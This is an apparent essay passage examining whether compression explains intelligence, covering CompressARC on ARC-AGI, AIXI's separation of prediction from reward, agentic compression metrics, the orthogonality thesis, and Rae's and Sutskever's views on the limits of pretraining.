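None of this settles whether a good compressor understands its data. In an interview for Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence* (2025), Yi Ma, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong, accepts that compression is how animals and people form memories and learn to predict the world. He doubts that it accounts for science. People have counted to 500, but nobody has observed that the numbers go on forever or that parallel lines never meet. Ma says this kind of abstraction is related to compression but seems to need "something more", and he leaves open what that is.

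He also thinks language models may only be memorising. He sees language as already a compressed code for what people learned through their senses, and argues that a model can find statistical patterns in that code without learning what it describes.

Ma's example of counting is weaker than it looks. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 500 needs an instruction to stop at 500, and without it the program is shorter and never ends. A preference for short programs can therefore lead from a finite list to an infinite rule. It is less clear how the same preference would lead someone to choose axioms and prove theorems from them, which is the larger part of what Ma means by abstraction. Since he offers no test for the missing ingredient, his doubt is more a research question than a refutation.

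Queloz and Beckmann's *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) explains more exactly how compression differs from understanding. The two philosophers are answering the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who said that "comprehension is compression", and their main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, but only Kepler could use the result to predict where Venus would be next.

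Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related, which makes it possible to predict and compress data about it. Compression is therefore a consequence of understanding, which they call its "representational shadow". They concede that compression alone "underdetermines what is understood". Even a zip program picks up real patterns, but only in strings of characters. One way to tell whether compression reflects understanding of the subject is to change the notation. If someone rewrote Brahe's catalogue with different symbols and abbreviations, the stenographer's method would save less space or none, while Kepler's laws would work as before.

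Two compressors could reach the same code length by capturing different things, which is a problem for the identity claim. The capability claim still holds, but with the qualification that what a model can do depends on which regularities it used to save the bits. Queloz and Beckmann therefore ask whether language models capture the world that text describes or only relations among words. They add that a grasp of grammar would already be deeper than a table of common word sequences.

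Queloz and Beckmann also care about the size of the model, which Rae's prequential accounting leaves out. People value understanding that they can remember and explain to others, such as the kind Kepler's laws provide. A huge network that predicts well has what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding. They count this as a form of understanding, so a model's size makes it less elegant but doesn't mean it has failed to understand.

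### How few bits reasoning takes

Another objection is that compression may be a poor measure of reasoning. Most of the bits in a compressed text record its wording, such as the choice of synonym, where a sentence ends and how a name is spelled. The steps that require thought may account for very few bits, so a small reduction in code length could accompany a large improvement in reasoning or no improvement at all.

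In an example that Queloz and Beckmann retell, Sutskever argues that a model has to follow the facts, lies and motives in a detective story to predict how it ends. But solving the crime may improve compression very little. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens at 2 bits each, and eight equally likely suspects. The whole book takes 200,000 bits, and the culprit's name takes 3. A model that solved the crime would save those 3 bits, or 0.0015% of the total, and perhaps somewhat more on the detective's explanation. A model that only learned the author's punctuation habits could easily save more.

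The objection does not contradict the strong correlations that Huang and colleagues found. Better training tends to improve the prediction of wording and of reasoning together, so total code length can track both even if it consists mostly of wording. But when a developer improves only a model's style, total code length is a poor measure of reasoning. It would be better to measure the bits at the points where the reasoning matters, such as the last line of a calculation.

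### Learning from a single puzzle

Researchers can also study compression on data that contain no words. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well a system picks up a new skill from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids linked by a hidden rule, such as "shift every object one cell to the right", and the system must produce the missing output for another grid. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) introduces CompressARC, a system inspired by the Hutter Prize that attempts each puzzle by compressing it.

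CompressARC learns from nothing except the puzzle in front of it:

1. The program starts a network of 76,000 parameters with random weights and gives it random numbers as input.
2. The network outputs probabilities for the colour of every cell in every grid, including the missing one.
3. The program adds up two costs in bits, one for specifying the input numbers and one for correcting the network's predictions of the known grids. The missing grid costs nothing, whatever its colours.
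4. The program adjusts the weights and the inputs to reduce the total, and repeats this 2,000 times. The network's output for the missing grid is the answer.

A rule that covers all the known grids is a short way to specify them, and the hope is that the same rule fills in the missing grid correctly. In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to their direction from the centre. Liao and Gu looked at what information was left in the input after training, and found the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is essentially the rule a person would state. They call this run lucky because in some repetitions the network lost a necessary piece of information and usually failed to recover.

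CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version of the benchmark, with two guesses and about 20 minutes per puzzle. A standard image network trained only on the same puzzle's examples solved 0.75%. The 20% score is striking for a system with no other training data, and it supports the idea that compression can produce something like reasoning.

That support is limited, partly because Liao and Gu built a great deal of knowledge into the network by hand. For instance, it treats rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and has special operations for extending patterns across a grid. The comparison with the standard network also does not separate the effect of compression from that of the design, because the two networks differed in both design and training objective.

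CompressARC also leaves its weights out of the total it minimises. At 2 bytes each, they would take up 152 KB, while a puzzle with five examples and grids of the largest size takes up only about 4.5 KB uncompressed. CompressARC therefore shortens only part of the description, and does not find a short program for the puzzle in the full sense of minimum description length.

Its score is low by current standards. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96% on the first version of the benchmark by February 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in this year's ARC Prize competition reached 91.25% on the harder second version. Those systems had far more resources. A closer comparison is the small network described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde), which was trained from scratch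 on the benchmark's puzzles alone. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, use no neural network and search directly for programs that best compress each puzzle.

| System | What it draws on | Version and test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time, hand-designed network | First, public | 20% |
| Vakde's network | ARC puzzles only | First, public | 44% |
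| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Large-scale pretraining | First, leaderboard | Over 96% |
| Case and Danger's program search | Hand-written pattern-matchers | Second, public | 13.33% |
| Best ARC Prize entry of 2026 | Open-source system, run offline | Second, private | 91.25% |

The versions and test sets differ, so only large differences in score mean much. A system can evidently find some abstract rules by compressing a single puzzle, but the highest-scoring systems do much more than compress.

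AI systems also proved major mathematical theorems in 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the model GPT-5.6 Sol with proving one of them, the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. These proofs refute the view that such systems cannot reason. But developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a successful answer, so the proofs do not show that compression alone produced their ability to reason.

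## Does compression leave out goals and values, and what follows for AGI?

Reinforcement learning depends on something that compression does not provide, a reward that marks some outcomes as better than others. Hutter had separated the two more than twenty years before Rae's talk, in a theoretical agent called AIXI. The agent acts in steps, and after each action it receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. To choose an action, it does the following:

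1. It finds every program that would have produced everything it has observed so far, given the actions it took.
2. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight.
3. It uses the weighted programs to predict what each possible plan would lead to, including the rewards.
4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. In its design, compression covers steps 1 to 3, which are Solomonoff induction, but not step 4, which needs a reward from outside to choose an action.

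Suppose that only two programs fit what the agent has seen of a dam. In the first, which is 10 bits long, opening the gate floods the valley. In the second, which is 12 bits long, opening it has no effect. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, so the agent expects a flood with probability 80% if it opens the gate, and no flood if it leaves the gate shut. This prediction alone doesn't determine whether the agent should open the gate, because that also depends on what earns reward. AIXI learns from experience which events bring reward, and better compression helps it learn this, but someone else decided what to reward.

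The natural reply is that better prediction makes any planner more effective. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the predicted probability of every event is off by at most ε, whichever plan the agent considers. The predicted expected reward of each plan is then also off by at most ε, so the plan the agent ranks first earns at most 2ε less on average than the best plan. Code length limits ε through Pinsker's inequality. If encoding any plan's outcome takes on average 0.01 bits more than it would with the true probabilities, ε is at most 0.06, and the agent loses at most 0.12 in expected reward.

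In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a small approximation of AIXI that used a data compression method as its predictor. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man from rewards alone.

But the guarantee holds only if the predictions are good for every plan, including those nobody has tried, while a code length measures predictions of data that already exist. If the dam's gate has always been shut, a model can compress the dam's log extremely well and still be unable to predict what opening the gate would do.

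### Measuring a whole agent in bits

In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) extend the use of code length from a model alone to an agentic system, meaning a model together with its tools, sources and checking programs. They say their most direct predecessor is the work on language modelling as compression, so their argument parallels Rae's.

In their scheme, the sender and receiver share the task description, and the sender transmits only what the receiver's system needs to reconstruct a target. The system's score is the average length of this message, and a tool's value is the number of bits it saves. When many outputs would be acceptable, the sender can transmit the number of a random seed that leads the system to one of them. If no seed works within the budget, the sender encodes the target exactly.

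| Component added | Target | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that reverses text | Reversed text, per byte | 2.877 | 0.742 |
| List of legal moves | Moves in recorded chess games, per move | 9.828 | 6.545 |
| Template from a related protein | Hidden parts of a protein sequence | 200.65 | 116.80 |
| Feedback from a checking program | Any protein that passes as a member of the right family | 402.99 | 27.58 |
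| Relevant documents | Answer to a question | 24.46 | 6.17 |

The measure can detect progress that a success rate misses. A component that raises the chance of success from 2^−100 to 2^−10 saves 90 bits, but the system would still almost always fail. The feedback experiment is less informative because most of its 375-bit saving follows from the success rate alone. Feedback raised that rate from 68% to 98%, and a success takes a few bits while a failure, judging by the averages, takes more than 1,000. All the experiments are small, and Qin and Zhang warn against extrapolating the numbers to deployed systems.

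The score also depends on the tasks, tools, computing budget and standard for an acceptable reconstruction that someone chooses beforehand. In an experiment with short stories, letting the sender try 64 summaries instead of one reduced the average message length from 292.1 bits to 127.5. Using a stricter judge of whether the story had been preserved made the messages longer. Qin and Zhang regard this dependence as a strength, since people always use a system under some such conditions.

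The standard of acceptance plays the same role here as the reward does in AIXI. In the chess experiment, the target was whatever move the player had made, good or bad. A system that put nearly all its probability on the best move would need many extra bits to encode each blunder. So the measure captures how much a system helps to reach a target that has already been chosen.

### Predicting values and pursuing them

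A model trained to predict text has to predict both a fraudster's letters and a doctor's. In an April 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, Rae said that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, covers "the whole distribution of both good, bad behavior". Developers then use post-training to remove many of these behaviours. A pretrained model may therefore predict very accurately what people value, and it can imitate people with all sorts of goals, but its code length doesn't select any of those goals.

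Suppose two agents are in charge of the dam. They share one predictor of the water level, but each applies its own fixed reward to the predictions. One gets 1 point if the valley stays dry, and the other gets 1 point if it floods. Their code lengths are exactly equal on the same log of gate positions and water levels. The first agent keeps the gate shut because it expects 1 point for doing so and only 0.2 for opening it. The second opens the gate because it expects 0.8 points for doing so and none for keeping it shut. A better predictor would make both agents better at earning their rewards.

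The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly the ability to find effective means to an end. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, so it does not predict which goals training on human text will tend to produce.

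In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise the serious objection that people can reflect on their goals and give up those that make no sense, which seems to be part of general intelligence. A machine with general intelligence in this sense might give up its own goals after examining them. If it has only instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is plausible, but it is less clear that the machine would surpass people in everything that matters. A defender of the thesis can answer that a machine might understand every argument against its goal and still keep it. Whether that would be a failure of intelligence depends on how broadly one defines intelligence, and building a better compressor would not settle the question.

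The two agents are a weak objection to the identity claim, because someone who thinks that intelligence is compression can say that they are equally intelligent and differ only in their goals, as Bostrom's thesis allows. A third agent is a stronger objection. It has the same predictor as the other two and the same reward as the agent that wants a dry valley, but it decides by tossing a coin. Its code length is no worse, yet by its own predictions it floods the valley 40% of the time. If intelligence includes the ability to achieve goals, as Hutter holds, then intelligence requires more than compression. None of this affects the capability claim, whose truth doesn't depend on the agent's goal.

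### Where new concepts come from

Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, object that a compressor relies on existing structures, such as rules of syntax or the distinction between objects and properties. The compression view, they say, does not explain where these structures come from. They see scientific revolutions as creating new structures. In their view, a truly intelligent system must introduce a category that its earlier framework lacked and have a reason why the new category makes better sense of experience. They argue that language models mostly recombine what they have already seen.

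One reply to the second requirement is that, under minimum description length, a new theory can shorten the total description of the evidence even if the theory itself takes longer to state. Suppose an old theory takes 1,000 bits to state and then needs 20 bits to encode each observation. A new one takes 5,000 bits to state, because it has to define an unfamiliar concept, but needs only 16 bits per observation. The new theory has the shorter total once there are more than 1,000 observations, and that saving is a reason to adopt the concept.

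Part of the first requirement can also be met. A general programming language can define any computable concept using a few basic operations, so it doesn't need to include the concept from the start. Scientists also build on existing concepts. Kepler's use of ellipses was new to planetary theory, but Greek geometers had studied them about 1,800 years earlier.

The reply leaves out the search for new theories. The rule can compare two theories once someone has stated both, but it gives no method for thinking of the second. Because gradient descent takes small steps, it may never get past a half-formed new theory that describes the data worse than the old one. Wang and Ji are therefore right that a preference for short descriptions doesn't explain discovery by itself. Their stronger view, that current systems cannot produce new structures, is difficult to reconcile with the mathematical results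 of 2026, unless one sets a standard of novelty that most human mathematicians would also fail.

### Does human text set a ceiling?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that a model that learns by compressing what people wrote is not limited by those people's abilities, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a scrambled string, and is easy to compute but designed to be extremely hard to reverse. Whoever writes the list can choose a text and compute its hash instantly. A model that reads from left to right is given the hash first, so it would have to reverse the function to predict the text. Similarly, scientists learn the results of an experiment by running it, while a model has to predict them from the first half of the paper.

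This shows that the task keeps getting harder beyond human level, but it doesn't show how capable training will make a model. If the password is one of 2^40 equally likely strings, a model that can't reverse the hash needs 40 bits to encode it. No partial understanding of the hash would reduce this to 39, so training can't teach the model to reverse it step by step. The model saves far more bits by improving its grammar and general knowledge.

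Evidence from chess suggests that a model can somewhat outperform the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Edwin Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached about 1,500 when it kept to its most probable moves. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose is often better than the typical player's move, but choosing it wouldn't correct a mistake they all share.

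The opposing argument is that text omits what nobody wrote down, including tacit skill and the results of experiments no one has run. If two theories give the existing text the same probability, no amount of compressing that text can show which is right. Rae told The Cognitive Revolution that it is hard to get people to write down their reasoning faithfully, and that what they write when asked to do so seems to be of little use for training. But he said essays and online discussions already contain a good deal of reasoning, which he thinks is partly why models learn to reason so well.

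Neither argument establishes a fixed limit. Missing information restricts what anyone can learn from a given body of text, but a system that runs experiments or checks its own answers produces new data, which it can also compress. However, such a system needs goals to decide which experiments to run.

### Whether pretraining is enough

Rae's own work since 2023 has moved in this direction. According to AI Engineer's *Jack Rae*, he co-led pretraining for Google's Gemini models, then led work on Gemini Thinking, which trains models to reason before they answer. AIwire (2025) listed him in July among the researchers Meta had hired for its new AI effort.

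In the April 2025 interview, Rae restated the compression argument and called it the one place where he has a strong theoretical conviction. He said that a model that compressed text as far as possible would best understand the world that produced it, but that "even that object is not what we really want for AGI". People want a system that follows instructions, does things nobody has done before and copes with unfamiliar environments, and he does not think the theory of pretraining covers these. When the interviewer asked whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything fundamentally new, Rae answered that it has to if they are to surpass people, which was an expectation rather than a result.

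Rae (2025), in *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, explained that an ordinary model can do only a limited amount of computation on a question before it starts to answer. A reasoning model first generates text for itself, sometimes thousands of tokens, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the final answer is correct. In one early run, the model proposed a formula, tested it, found that it failed and tried something else, although nobody had prescribed those steps. Rae presents this thinking as a further source of improvement that multiplies the gains from pretraining.

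His figures also bear on the identity claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at about the 50th percentile of participants in the USA Math Olympiad, and at about the 65th with Deep Think, a mode that uses the same model but runs longer, parallel lines of thought. The code length is the same in both cases if compression is measured by the underlying model's immediate predictions. Letting the model think before it predicts each token might shorten the code, but the compression score would then depend on the computing budget, as it does for Qin and Zhang.

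Rae ended his talk with the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who developed a great deal of new mathematics from a single textbook. Rae wants models to do the same, but Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description, barely reflects such work. A short program can list everything that follows from a set of axioms, so the theorems as a body add almost nothing to that length. Their value comes from the effort of finding the interesting ones, which description length doesn't measure.

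Sutskever has been more openly critical of pretraining. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his prediction that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that progress would not stall but that "something important" would still be missing. He has ideas about what that is, but said he could not discuss them freely. The proofs of 2026 don't directly test his prediction about scale, because they also relied on reinforcement learning.

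Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, says in his 2026 talk *The Base Model is Dead* that developers now adapt pretraining to teach what later reinforcement learning will need. This makes a short code length on general text less of an aim in itself. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the idea that learning should ever stop, saying in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that "all learning is continual." His objection applies to models whose weights developers freeze before release, but much less to prequential coding, in which the model keeps learning to the end of the data.

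In these statements, Rae and Sutskever add to the compression argument without withdrawing it. Rae still holds the theory but thinks AGI needs more than compression. In 2023, Sutskever used compression to explain why unlabelled data helps with other tasks, and a shortage of such data does not contradict that explanation.

His complaint about generalisation does point to something that barely affects code length on a very large corpus, which is how quickly a model learns. Children learn to speak from perhaps 100 million words or fewer. If a model learned that quickly and saved 14 bits on each of its first 100 million tokens, the prequential code in the earlier example of a trillion-token corpus would shrink by 175 MB out of 250 GB, or less than a tenth of one per cent.
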